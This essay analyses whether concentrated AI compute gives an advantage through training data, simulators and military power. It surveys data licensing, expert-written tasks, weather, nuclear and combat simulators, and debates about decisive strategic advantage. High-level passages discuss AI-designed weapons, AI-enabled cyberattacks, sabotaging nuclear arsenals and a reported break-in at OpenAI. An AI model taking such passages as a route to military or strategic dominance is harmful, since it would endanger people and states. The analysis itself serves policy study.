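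Another method is to have an AI model rewrite existing text. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) trains generators that keep producing useful variations on the same human-written source. However, *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) finds that the gains from both repetition and paraphrase level off as compute rises. This evidence all comes from small or medium-sized AI models, and 200 million tokens is one fifty-thousandth of a large training set in 2024. If it holds at full size, the developer with the most chips can get the most out of text that everyone has, so a lead in compute is partly a lead in data.

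### What archives cost

In 2025, the Wall Street Journal, the Washington Post, Bild and Le Monde allowed OpenAI's crawlers in their robots.txt files while barring others, which Bouchaud and Ramaciotti attribute to licensing agreements. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2024 that its parent company, News Corp, could receive more than $250 million from OpenAI over five years.

Taking text without permission can cost more. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books, to settle a lawsuit by authors whose work it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The judge had already ruled that training on lawfully bought books was fair use, so Anthropic was paying for the piracy.

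These sums are small compared with the cost of chips. Barber and Denain, writing for Epoch AI, cite a projection that OpenAI would spend about $19 billion on compute for research and development in 2026. Strict copyright enforcement could concentrate AI development further, even if authors get paid, because a leading developer can afford several settlements of Anthropic's size and a university or small startup can't afford one.

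### Tasks written by experts

Developers now also train AI models by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a program grades each attempt, and training strengthens whatever worked. This requires tasks that can be graded reliably and a place to do them, such as a working copy of a spreadsheet program or a travel website. Barber and Denain asked 18 people in the business what these cost. A task usually sells for $200 to $2,000. A copy of a simple website costs about $20,000, and one interviewee mentioned about $300,000 for a good imitation of the office chat program Slack.

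Two founders independently told Barber and Denain that buyers pay four to five times as much to keep a task from rivals. A rival can still commission a similar task from someone else, because the scarce input is skilled people's time. Mercor, one of the largest suppliers, pays about two-thirds of its revenue to the lawyers, doctors, researchers and other experts it hires. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (茄子, 2026) puts that revenue at $614 million for the first half of 2026, about 91 percent of it from companies that build AI models. Mercor's customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

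The suppliers also sell across borders. Chinese developers can evidently hire American experts, even though they have to smuggle the best American chips. The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that Mercor is seeking Chinese AI developers as clients. The six largest Chinese labs already spend about $500 million a year with American data firms, according to a Forbes report cited in EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*.

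Developers are more secretive about the data they order. Scale AI had revenue above $1.4 billion in 2024 and worked for all the major labs. After its deal with Meta, several of them mostly stopped using it, which SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* attributes to their not wanting Meta to learn which data they wanted most. They switched to other suppliers and seem to have lost little.

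### The loop from users to better AI models

Records of use are harder for a rival to obtain, because only the company that serves an AI system's users sees what they wanted, which answers they kept and where they had to correct it. If these records improve the company's next model, and the better model attracts more users, those users produce more records and the leader's advantage grows. In *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, Marciniak (2026) counts usage data that improves later products among the sources of large companies' power, but describes the mechanism without measuring it.

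Some evidence suggests that the first half of the loop works. Barber and Denain report that companies like Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, can turn user data into training tasks. In 2025 Cursor retrained its autocomplete on which suggestions users had accepted and rejected, and reported that the new version made 21 percent fewer suggestions and that users accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate. Autocomplete is close to an ideal case because every suggestion gets an immediate yes or no, whereas someone who asks a chatbot for career advice may not know for years whether it was good.

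Market prices are further evidence of this. Huang and Wang (2026), in *AI 数据公司凶猛*, report that Chinese AI developers pay 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $150 to $440) for one record of a user's behavior and around 10,000 yuan for a complete record of a piece of office work. Buyers presumably expect to benefit from the data, although they have begun to test whether it improves their models and have blacklisted sellers of messy data.

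This market also weakens the loop, because a developer with few users can buy the records. Huang and Wang write that the founder of a profitable AI application asked an acquaintance at the Chinese developer DeepSeek for technical advice, and the acquaintance suggested giving up the product and selling the data.

Recent history also gives reason to doubt that data from users is a decisive advantage. Google and Meta had billions of users in 2022, but OpenAI, which had very few, released the chatbot that started the AI boom. DeepSeek-V3 caught up with GPT-4 before DeepSeek's own chatbot became widely popular. These cases show that a developer can build a leading or nearly leading model without a large stock of such data, though the data may still help a company that already has one. A clean test would be to train the same leading model with and without its users' records, but the companies able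 to do this have little reason to publish the result.

Rivals can also acquire what a leading AI company learns from its users. In *distillation*, a rival trains its own model on the answers of the leader's model and gains much of the ability behind them without seeing the users' records. Public datasets contain a lot of this synthetic text, meaning text written by AI models. In Longpre, Singh and colleagues' audit, the amount of synthetic text was less than a thousandth of the amount from encyclopedias in 2020 and a tenth of it by 2024. ChatGPT and GPT-4 were the most common sources. OpenAI's terms forbid using their output to build competing products, but people published the datasets anyway.

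Distillation lets a follower copy only the abilities that the leader has already put on sale, which favors the leader. Usage data may therefore give the leader a head start of some months, but it seems much less likely to keep others out permanently.

### Data that states hold

Governments own records that web crawlers cannot reach, and China has an explicit policy of using them. In 2020 the Chinese government named data a factor of production alongside land, labor, capital and technology. It set up a National Data Administration in 2023, and in 2024 it told public bodies to open more of their records or license them to companies. These steps make the government's aims fairly clear, but they are weak evidence of how much useful training data Chinese developers have received. The developers' large purchases from American suppliers suggest that public records do not replace expert-written tasks.

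Recordings of modern war are among the rarest data, and Ukraine has the best-documented archive. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence says in *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models* that the Avengers Labs platform holds 5 million battlefield images labelled to show tanks, artillery, infantry or drones. Most come from DELTA, the army's system for tracking the battle.

Five million images is not a large quantity, equivalent to less than two days of video at 30 frames a second. They are valuable because they are labelled and varied, and because new ones keep arriving as equipment and camouflage change. The variety comes from the tens of thousands of combat flights on which Ukrainian crews collected them. The ministry reports that a detection system trained on the archive processes more than 100,000 drone video streams a month and finds 70 percent of enemy targets. It gives no false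 alarm rate, so the 70 percent is hard to judge, because a system can find more targets by also flagging more objects that are not targets.

Countries that have not fought a war like Ukraine's have no comparable archive. In *Ukraine is the first country in the world to open real battlefield data*, the ministry calls the archive unique, which is probably an overstatement because Russia is fighting along the same front and can film it too.

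Ukraine keeps the archive scarce by letting companies train on it without giving them copies they could pass on. A government resolution of March 2026 lets approved companies train their AI models on the platform without direct access to the databases, and bars firms with Russian owners or managers from applying. Britain became the first foreign government to get access, through an agreement signed in August 2026. Livingstone (2026), in *Ukraine's deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies*, reports that Ukraine anonymizes the data and releases it after a delay, that British companies can't download it, and that Britain is inviting up to a dozen of them to submit proposals.

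In return, the UK government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning technology* promises help from British universities, researchers and technology companies. One early project will explore low-power AI chips for drones. Ukraine also relies on foreign software. Its second platform, Brave1 Dataroom, which holds images of Russian attack drones, runs on software from the American company Palantir, according to the Ukrainian defence ministry's *Ministry of Defence launches Brave1 Dataroom*. By June 2026, more than 100 Ukrainian companies were training AI models there, the ministry's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom* reports.

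## An inventory of high-fidelity simulators and who controls them

Simulator builders need records of the real world as much as AI developers do. They use these records to set a program's parameters and to find errors in its results. Nobody has counted the world's simulators by owner, and simulators, like data, have no common unit. It is more useful than a count to ask who controls each kind and what a newcomer with plenty of compute would still lack.

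### Nuclear weapons

The United States stopped testing nuclear weapons underground in 1992. Three years later it launched the Stockpile Stewardship Program to keep its warheads safe and reliable without such tests, according to the Department of Energy's *NNSA and Livermore Lab achieve milestone with El Capitan*. Scientists at the Livermore, Los Alamos and Sandia laboratories simulate how high explosive squeezes a warhead's core, how the nuclear reactions start and spread, and how decades of storage affect the materials.

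They also simulate warheads that are damaged or badly made. In Nextgov's *El Capitan supercomputer is ready to handle nuclear stockpile and AI workflows* (2025), Rob Neely of Livermore says the newest machine can account for manufacturing imperfections and "abnormal and hostile environments." These cases need a lot of computing because a flaw such as a crack on one side breaks the symmetry that lets programmers simulate a warhead in two dimensions instead of three.

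That machine, El Capitan, performs 1.742 quintillion calculations per second. The agency in charge of the warheads used to manage about one advanced simulation a month and can now run hundreds a year, according to Service to America Medals' *Thuc Hoang and the Advanced Simulation and Computing Team*, an award citation and so a friendly source. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *ASC Newsletter Volume 8 Issue 3* confirms that the laboratory already uses El Capitan for its annual assessment of the stockpile. ExchangeMonitor's *Lawrence Livermore deploys Lynx supercomputer for stockpile stewardship* (2026) reports that Livermore added another cluster for weapons work, Lynx, in June 2026.

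El Capitan is small by the standards of AI data centers. Its roughly 44,500 AMD chips each have about the 8-bit speed of an H100, which makes it about a seventh the size of Colossus 1. But warhead programs need 64-bit arithmetic, and chipmakers have cut back on that in their newest AI chips. Nvidia's B300 does 64-bit calculations many times more slowly than the older H100. Programmers can work around this for some calculations, but a company with a million H100-equivalents of the latest chips still can't do 20 times as much 64-bit work as El Capitan.

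Nuclear test data are much scarcer than computers. The United States carried out more than 1,000 nuclear tests, the Soviet Union 715, France 210, and Britain and China 45 each. India, Pakistan and North Korea have carried out a handful each. Weapons scientists check a simulation program by simulating an old test and comparing the result with the recorded measurements. They also check parts of the program against new experiments, including some at Livermore's National Ignition Facility, where lasers crush pellets of fusion fuel.

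A state without nuclear test records could buy the computers and write a program, but it would have little idea how wrong the answers were. That matters a great deal for a compact modern warhead, but less for a crude weapon like the Hiroshima bomb, which the United States dropped without having tested the design.

Experienced people are scarce too. Anyone who was 30 at the last American nuclear test is now 64. Staff can also save time in ways that faster machines would not. Sandia cut one kind of modeling for the W93, a planned submarine warhead, from six months to six weeks, which the Livermore newsletter attributes to a partnership between the simulation team and the warhead team.

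### Weather and hurricanes

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs one of the best global weather simulators on behalf of 23 member states and 12 cooperating states. ECMWF's *Supercomputer facility* puts the contract for its current machine at just over 80 million euros, a small fraction of what Huawei's data center at Horinger cost.

The measurements are harder to replace than the machine. According to ECMWF's *From space to forecast*, the center receives about 800 million observations every day and makes about 60 million of them available for forecasting after quality checks. Most of those come from around 90 satellite instruments, and others come from weather stations, balloons, aircraft, ships and buoys. The center combines the new measurements with its latest short forecast, allowing for errors in both, to get a starting state for the whole atmosphere.

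ECMWF applied the same method to old measurements to build ERA5, a consistent reconstruction of the world's weather since 1940. ECMWF's *Powering the AI weather revolution* reports that most of the leading AI forecasters were trained on ERA5.

*Data-driven weather forecasts* (Moldovan, 2025) explains how ECMWF's own AI forecaster learned from this archive. The model receives the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago and predicts the state six hours ahead. Training adjusts it until its predictions come close to the ERA5 data, without giving it the equations of motion. For a ten-day forecast, the model repeats this step 40 times, using its own output as the next input. ECMWF put it into daily service in February 2025 and found it up to 20 percent better than leading physics simulators on some measures, including the tracks of tropical storms (ECMWF, 2025).

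Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026), which accompanied a paper in *Nature* that August, describes an AI model for forecasting hurricanes, trained on nearly 20 terabytes of atmospheric data and the records of almost 5,000 storms. On storms from 2023 and 2024, its three-day forecasts were on average as accurate as earlier programs' two-day forecasts. The developers say this much progress would usually take a decade.

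The 2026 season tested the model on new storms. Through September 6, its errors in predicting where storms would go were up to 30 percent smaller than those of the US National Hurricane Center's official five-day forecasts (Lowry, 2026, *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*). Its predictions of storm strength were only as accurate as the official ones. In October, three days before Hurricane Isaias hit Florida, the model predicted the time of landfall to within a few hours. The European and American physics simulators predicted landfall too far west and at least a day late (Lowry, 2026, *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal*).

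There are reasons to discount this record a little. Isaias was the only Atlantic hurricane of 2026, according to NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026), though a busy Pacific season provided more cases. James Franklin, who compiled the season's figures, and Wallace Hogsett, whose company analyzed Isaias, are both co-authors of DeepMind's paper. The official forecasters also give up some accuracy on purpose. Computer forecasts can swing back and forth every six hours, and the center changes its own more gradually so that officials can plan evacuations. But *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that the center's director agrees DeepMind's model was the best on Isaias's path, though he says the center's blend of several programs did better on its strength. Storm tracks are measured, so a false claim about accuracy would soon be exposed.

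Physics simulators still do better than AI models on unprecedented weather. Carbon Brief's *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts* describes a 2026 study of record-breaking heat, cold and wind. The AI models tended to underestimate both record heat and record cold, and they did worse when records were broken by larger margins. Learned simulators may also be unreliable for other situations that have never happened, such as a war between great powers.

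### Why weather simulation became cheap and spread

A physics simulator advances the weather a few minutes at a time, while an AI forecaster jumps six hours. Moldovan compares the costs in the units ECMWF uses to account for computer time:

- one physics forecast: 180,000 units
- one AI forecast: 0.3 units
- making ERA5, once: 15 billion units.

By this measure an AI forecast is 600,000 times cheaper. It also uses about 1,000 times less energy and takes roughly 3 minutes instead of 30. Training also uses energy, but *Energy and carbon footprint considerations for data-driven weather forecasting models* (Rieutord, Mignon and colleagues, 2026) included it and still found that AI forecasters used 21 to 1,273 times less energy over a year.

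Producing ERA5 took as much computer time as about 83,000 physics forecasts (15 billion ÷ 180,000). If every developer had needed to produce such an archive first, few would have entered the field. European governments funded ERA5 and made it freely available, so Google, Huawei, Nvidia, Microsoft and several universities could all start from the same archive. If the archive had been secret, only its owner could have used it to make forecasts with so little computing.

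The finished AI models have also spread. Google DeepMind has published the code and parameters of its hurricane model, which produces a 15-day forecast in under a minute on one TPU. At that speed, a thousand versions of a storm take less than 17 hours on one chip, or about 10 minutes on 100. A smaller version of the model runs on a free online service. An official at the US weather agency told Fortune (2025) that AI would "democratize weather modeling".

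Each forecast still needs a fresh starting state. Pinnington, Prieto Nemesio and Moldovan, in *Operational release of AIFS Single 1.0*, point out that the vast majority of AI forecasters depend on ECMWF for this as well as for training data. ECMWF opened its whole catalogue of real-time forecasts to everyone in October 2025, though it may charge for delivering the largest files (ECMWF, 2025). It could reverse that policy, which would leave a forecaster in another country with an excellent AI model but no current starting state to run it on. ECMWF is experimenting with AI models that predict directly from raw observations. If these models work, forecasters will no longer need a physics simulator to prepare the starting state, but they will need satellites just as much.

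### Engineering and chip design

Car makers simulate crashes before they wreck a prototype. Chip designers have little choice but to simulate a circuit before paying a factory to make it, because preparing the factory to print an advanced chip costs tens of millions of dollars and nobody can rewire the chip afterward. Design software checks whether billions of transistors will give the right answers, whether signals will arrive on time and whether the chip will overheat.

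Three companies sell most of this software. The market research company TrendForce put their 2024 shares at 31 percent for Synopsys, 30 percent for Cadence and 13 percent for Siemens EDA. Synopsys and Cadence are American, while Siemens EDA is based in the United States but belongs to the German company Siemens. These three shares alone give a Herfindahl-Hirschman Index of 2,030, so the market is highly concentrated.

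In July 2025 Synopsys, which makes software for designing chips, completed its purchase of Ansys for about $35 billion. Ansys is a leading maker of simulators for stress, heat, airflow and electromagnetic fields, so Synopsys now also sells many of the tools for simulating the machine around a chip. US regulators approved the merger on condition that the companies sell off their few competing products.

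Customers can run most of these programs on ordinary servers. A newcomer would find it harder to match decades of debugged code or to get the measurements that chip factories supply. TSMC makes trial transistors for each new manufacturing process, measures them, and shares the results confidentially with customers and software vendors. Engineers later test the software by comparing the finished chips with the simulated ones.

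The US government tried to use this dependence in late May 2025, when it told the three vendors that they needed licenses to sell design software to China. It withdrew the restriction in early July as part of a trade truce in which China agreed to ease limits on rare earth exports. China also had leverage over Synopsys because the merger needed Chinese approval, which came less than two weeks after the restriction ended.

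The controls lasted five weeks, which was too short to show whether Chinese chip designers could manage with domestic software. They could presumably have kept using their existing copies until the licenses expired, and would have had the most trouble when they moved to a new manufacturing process. Later that July, Cadence agreed to plead guilty to selling design tools to China's National University of Defense Technology. American officials believe the university's supercomputers support simulations of nuclear explosions, so controls on chip-design software can also limit nuclear simulation.

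### Combat

The US Air Force Research Laboratory owns the Advanced Framework for Simulation, Integration and Modeling, or AFSIM, which simulates battles. Boeing wrote the original version, and the laboratory now distributes it to US agencies, contractors and some allies. An analyst describes each aircraft, ship, radar and missile, and the rules the crews will follow. AFSIM then simulates the battle over time, calculating who detects whom and which missiles hit. It can repeat the battle many times with different random numbers.

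AFSIM runs on a desktop computer, and a competent team of programmers could write something like it. But they could not easily get data on real weapons, such as the distance at which a particular radar detects a particular aircraft. Armed forces measure their own weapons on test ranges and keep the results secret. They have to rely on intelligence estimates for an enemy's weapons, and these may be badly wrong.

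The Joint Simulation Environment is built for much greater detail. At a naval air station in Maryland, pilots sit in F-35 cockpits that run the aircraft's own software and fight simulated air defenses denser than any test range can reproduce. The Pentagon required 64 trials there before approving full-rate production of the F-35. Testers finished them in September 2023, years late. More computing power would probably not have saved much time, because engineers had to build the simulated threats and show that the simulated F-35 behaved like the real one in flight.

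The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, which works mainly for the US government, announced its GenWar lab in 2025 and planned to open it in 2026. In GenWar, a planner describes a course of action in ordinary English, a language model turns this into input for AFSIM, and AFSIM calculates what happens. Other AI models can play advisers or enemy commanders. This could save weeks of preparation and let planners try many more ideas, but the results still depend on AFSIM's rules and weapon files.

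China has similar programs, but much less about them is public. The Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation runs a platform called Miaosuan, on which people and AI programs fight simulated battles. The *South China Morning Post* reported in 2024 that researchers at a Chinese military college had built an "AI commander" for large simulated exercises. Outsiders can't tell how good the weapon data behind these programs are. China has not fought a large war since 1979, so its simulator developers have even less recent combat data than American developers do.

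### Learned worlds and robot training

Some AI developers are now trying to simulate everyday scenes with trained models, as AI forecasters did with weather. They train a model on video to generate the next image from the previous ones and an action, such as a step forward or a turn of a steering wheel. Google DeepMind's Genie 3, announced in August 2025, generates scenes that a user can move through at 24 frames a second and that stay consistent for a few minutes. Nvidia trained its Cosmos models on 20 million hours of video, using 10,000 H100s for about three months, and lets anyone download them.

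Robot developers also use simulators with hand-coded physics, in which thousands of copies of a robot can practice at once. The best known are free. Google DeepMind bought one, MuJoCo, in 2021 and published its code. Nvidia gives away its Isaac software, which runs on Nvidia chips, so the company can profit from selling chips without restricting who uses the simulator.

Developers need real robots to check these simulators. They run the same task in the simulator and on a real robot, then measure how much performance drops on the robot. They call this drop the *sim-to-real gap*. A generated scene can look realistic even if a cup in it weighs nothing and has almost no friction. That is good enough for a game, but a robot that learned to grip that cup may drop a real one.

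### What is scarce in each family

| Simulators | Main holders | Scarcest input | Check against reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | the five states with many tests | secret test records, experienced designers | old tests, small experiments |
| Weather | ECMWF, national agencies, AI developers | worldwide measurements | every day |
| Engineering and chips | Synopsys, Cadence, Siemens | proven code, factory measurements | every prototype or chip |
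| Combat | armed forces and their contractors | secret weapon data, intelligence | parts on test ranges, whole wars hardly ever |
| Learned worlds | Google, Nvidia and other AI developers | compute, recordings of actions and their results | trials with robots |

A company with a very large share of the world's AI chips would have its clearest advantage in learned worlds. It could also run more weather scenarios than anyone else, though rivals can already run a thousand on modest hardware. In the other three families, it would first need data or code from owners who have good reasons to keep it. A government is better placed because it can order its own laboratories and armed forces to cooperate. The United States has leading simulators in all five families.

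An armed force might try to copy the approach used for weather by running AFSIM millions of times and training an AI model on the results. The AI model would then imitate AFSIM using very little computing power. But ERA5 combines a simulation with measurements, which correct it wherever it drifts from the real atmosphere. An archive of simulated battles has no comparable correction, so the AI model would also learn AFSIM's mistakes.

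## The argument that more compute brings military dominance, and the replies

A combat simulator like AFSIM can only test weapons that an analyst has already described. Writers who expect a lead in compute to bring military dominance are mostly thinking of weapons that don't exist yet, which huge numbers of AI systems would invent. Their argument is the military form of the four-link chain from inputs to an irreversible outcome. It comes in several versions, but the full case needs six premises:

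1. One holder, usually the United States in these accounts, has much more compute than any rival and keeps it.
2. As AI systems take over AI research, more compute means faster research, so the holder's AI models get further ahead.
3. Rivals can't close the gap by stealing or copying.
4. Better AI designs better weapons, and factories produce enough of them before rivals can respond.
5. The weapons work even against a country with nuclear weapons.
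6. Rivals don't attack while they still can.

There is good evidence for the difference in compute, and some indirect evidence that having more compute speeds up research. The other premises are forecasts about weapons nobody has built and decisions no government has yet faced.

### Four versions of the argument

Bostrom's 2014 version of the argument relied on one project's AI improving itself too quickly for anyone else to react. The project would hardly need to start with more chips than its rivals.

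Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that slower AI progress could also give one project a decisive advantage. He thought a great power of the industrial era could have conquered the world with a 30-year lead over everyone else, since one warship of a new type could defeat whole fleets of the old type. If AI makes progress 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of four months to three years should be enough. He put the chance that a single project would gain a decisive advantage at 30 percent or more.

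Kokotajlo later found a serious mistake in this argument, which he explained in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage). He had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. If each project discovers 10 ideas a year and the leader has 30 that nobody else knows, its rivals need three years to catch up. If everyone's research becomes ten times faster, they need less than four months. The lead needed for conquest also shrinks, from 30 years to 3, but it is 300 ideas either way and the leader still has only 30, so faster progress for everyone doesn't help the leader.

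A leader gains an advantage if it does a large part of the world's research itself and keeps the results secret. Kokotajlo guesses that doing 30 percent of the strategically relevant research would probably be enough for a company at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. Concentrated compute matters because, if AI systems do the research, whoever has most of the chips can do most of the research.

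Aschenbrenner gives the fullest version of the argument in Situational Awareness (2024). He expects *superintelligence*, AI far better than people at nearly all mental work, to give its owner billions of automated scientists and engineers, which could fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. A lead of one to three years could then be as decisive as the technological lead that defeated Iraq in 1991, and even a few months might be enough. He admits that nobody knows the limits of science or how many obstacles could slow progress.

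Anthropic's *2028* (2026) makes the argument more cautiously. More compute lets a developer run more experiments and find better algorithms, and AI models that help with the research strengthen this effect. Anthropic thinks the right policies could secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, and that a government could put new military abilities into the field "in weeks, not years". But it expects a continuing contest with no finish line, so it stops well short of claiming a decisive advantage.

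Anthropic recommends tighter controls on its Chinese competitors and would benefit from them. Aschenbrenner founded an investment firm focused on AI at about the time the essay came out. Neither has much reason to understate what AI will do, though that doesn't make either of them wrong. Kokotajlo has different motives. He left OpenAI and now runs the AI Futures Project, and a Lawfare podcast introduced his latest work as a plan for delaying superintelligence.

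### What nine times the compute buys

In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (October 2026), Avi Parrack of the research group Forethought puts the US lead over China in AI compute at 9 to 1, which is within the range of published chip counts. If the two countries' models are equally capable and need the same compute to run, the United States can run about nine times as many copies. Parrack treats these copies as workers who could design equipment, write software or defend networks, with several American defenders for every Chinese attacker.

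The ratio could be even larger outside research. Give China 1 unit of compute and the United States 9, and suppose China puts half of its unit into research. If the United States spends the same half unit on research, the compute left for other work is

(9 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 17,

or 17 times as much as China has left. This counts American research only once. If four competing companies each spent half a unit, 7 units would remain, and the ratio would be 14.

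Earlier pieces made the labor argument with different ratios. ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI Will Match America's* used roughly 10 to 1, while RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) gave the United States 77 percent of total capacity and China 12 percent, or about 6 to 1.

Research speed rises much less than the number of workers, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. Parrack estimates that one leading American developer has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart and that this may make its research about 1.9 times faster. If speed rises as some power *a* of compute, then

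3.5^*a* = 1.9, so *a* = ln 1.9 ÷ ln 3.5 ≈ 0.51.

Research speed rises roughly with the square root of compute (a power of 0.5), so a developer needs about four times the compute to work twice as fast. If each country could pool all its chips in a single project, a 9 to 1 lead would make American research about three times as fast.

The square root is only as reliable as Parrack's estimate of 1.9, which he offers as a rough guess. In *America and China*, an essay for Freedom Frequency, Dan Wang of the Hoover Institution puts the American lead in AI models at six to nine months in November 2026. If American developers work 1.9 times as fast and none of their work leaks, they add almost 11 months to that lead every year, and it would reach 17 to 20 months by late 2027. That would match Anthropic's hopes. But American developers have had more compute for years, and their lead is still less than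 a year. Either the formula doesn't fit research that people still largely direct, or Chinese developers recover most of the lead by copying.

The formula may fit better once AI systems do nearly all the research. According to IFP, a Washington think tank, over 1,300 employees of frontier developers signed a letter in July 2026 saying that their companies were close to that point. These employees are well placed to know, and if they are right, how much the lead grows over the next year or two will be a much better test of the formula than anything available now.

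### Theft and imitation

Aschenbrenner thinks rivals could steal the lead. He wrote that weak security made it trivial for China to infiltrate American AI companies, and that China could start its own rapid takeoff by stealing an automated AI researcher, so he wanted the companies locked down. Parrack likewise calls the American research lead illusory as long as China can copy it overnight.

Security at AI labs still looked poor in 2026. *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China* (Harjas, 2026) describes how the cybersecurity startup Hacktron broke into OpenAI in July by taking over two employees' accounts. Copying the parameters of OpenAI's best model would be harder than getting into an account, but an intelligence service has more people and time than a startup.

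Much of the copying happens without theft. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, most advances by one country quickly spread to the other or get stolen, and China's best-known AI models are not clearly more compute-efficient. Epoch AI notes that when both sides use the same method, a tenfold gap in compute remains tenfold.

Theft therefore threatens a lead in research much more than a lead in labor, because a thief with a ninth of the chips can still run only a ninth as many copies. It could end overnight the advantage from the hoarded ideas Kokotajlo describes and the lead of 12 to 24 months Anthropic discusses, but Parrack's nine-to-one advantage in workers would remain. The argument for dominance would then depend on what a country can do with nine times as many equally clever workers, which is a much weaker position than having the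 only superintelligence.

### New weapons and the time they take

Writers propose fairly similar routes to dominance. AI could break into an enemy's networks and shut down its infrastructure or armed forces. Factories could build millions of drones, including mouse-sized ones that reach nuclear weapons undetected and sabotage them. Better sensors could find hidden submarines and mobile missile launchers, and cheap interceptors could stop whatever the enemy still fired. AI might also invent biological weapons, or something nobody has thought of.

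Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, sort these weapons by their effect. Some would give "subnuclear dominance", which lets a state push others around but leaves their nuclear weapons usable. Others would give a "strategic monopoly", which overturns the nuclear balance as well. Only the monopoly amounts to a decisive strategic advantage. (Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded Scale AI.)

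Cyberattack is the quickest route from compute to military dominance because it needs no factory, and it is the route with the best evidence. The makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025 after Anthropic gave them access to its model Mythos Preview. An attacker with sole access to the model could have exploited those bugs. Defenders can also use such a model to fix bugs, so whoever gets it first has an advantage until the other side has patched its systems.

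The other routes need hardware. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) makes the most careful case that AI could supply it, and the argument doesn't assume better robots. Aerospace companies spend much of their money on engineers and paperwork, and AI could do most of that work. Pimpale expects the cost of developing and making military hardware to fall to about a tenth by the mid-2030s for the country with the AI lead.

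Pimpale's own figures make a tenfold cost reduction look optimistic. At two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, research took 28 to 48 percent of spending, administration 21 to 22 percent, and production 31 to 51 percent. If AI did all the research and administration for free, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. For a tenfold reduction, production would also have to become roughly 70 to 80 percent cheaper. Pimpale's partial answer is that production includes some office work, and the price of parts includes their suppliers' research. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000 but contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of components. Still, cheaper engineering doesn't by itself reduce the cost of fuel, metal, test ranges and technicians.

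Even a tenfold saving might not be enough for missile defense. In Pimpale's example, a nuclear missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so the defender runs out of money first. He then supposes that the price of an interceptor falls to $100,000, which would reverse the advantage but requires a hundredfold saving. A tenfold saving would only make the prices equal, and the attacker could then add cheap decoys.

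The compute lead could also shrink before Pimpale's savings arrive if American sanctions remain poorly enforced. In *Why America Wins*, Kokotajlo's organization, the AI Futures Project, expects the United States to lead if AI takes off before the 2030s. But it thinks China could make significant numbers of its own chips by the early 2030s if enforcement remains poor, or by the late 2030s if it is strict.

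Robot factories would get around many of these limits. Aschenbrenner expects them to multiply fast enough to produce billions of drones. On present evidence, such factories would help China at least as much as the United States, since Astral Codex Ten says China leads in most advanced manufacturing and in building infrastructure.

### Nuclear deterrence

Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, set out the nuclear objection in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025 and developed it in an interview that 80,000 Hours published in March 2026. As long as a weaker state can answer any attack with a devastating nuclear strike, there is a limit to what a stronger state can force it to do. The ability to absorb an attack and still retaliate is called a *second-strike capability*. An attacker could remove it by destroying every weapon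 before launch, cutting the links between leaders and launch crews, or shooting down the missiles launched in retaliation.

Destroying every weapon demands extraordinary reliability. Suppose a country has 100 mobile launchers and an attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one. If the chances are independent, the attacker gets all 100 only 37 percent of the time:

0.99^100 ≈ 0.37.

With a 99.9 percent chance of success against each launcher, the attacker still misses at least one about 10 percent of the time. In practice the chances wouldn't be independent, because a decoy that fools the attacker's software in one valley would probably fool it in the next, so several launchers could survive together. Submarines are a greater danger, since one can carry as many as 200 warheads.

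Pimpale thinks satellites could find the submarines. In some conditions, space-based radar can pick up the wake of a moving submarine, and in clear weather lasers can detect one within 200 meters of the surface. Underwater drones would then follow it. The radar satellites could also track launchers on land. These methods might work well against a navy that didn't change its tactics, but a captain who knows about them can slow down, go deeper or stay under cloud. Winter-Levy doubts that anyone could build enough underwater drones to watch even part of the ocean continuously.

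Defenders can also hide their forces cheaply by hanging nets over roads, building dummy launchers, or playing recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. None of these methods needs AI as good as the attacker's. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* reports that the political scientist Edward Geist goes further and argues that AI may help deception more than detection. That would make nuclear forces safer.

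Attacking the command network has a different weakness, because planners can't rehearse it on the real target without appearing to start a war. They would have to practice on a simulated copy of a secret network, and the copy would be only as good as their spies' information. Even a successful attack might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry sealed orders from the prime minister for use if Britain has been destroyed, and the Soviet Union built a system meant to launch missiles automatically if its leaders were dead.

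Missile defense would have to stop any missiles that survived a first strike. Winter-Levy cites a possible cost of about $3.5 trillion over 20 years for an American system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. Even a system that stopped every missile would not stop other nuclear attacks, such as one using Russia's nuclear torpedo or a bomb smuggled into a port.

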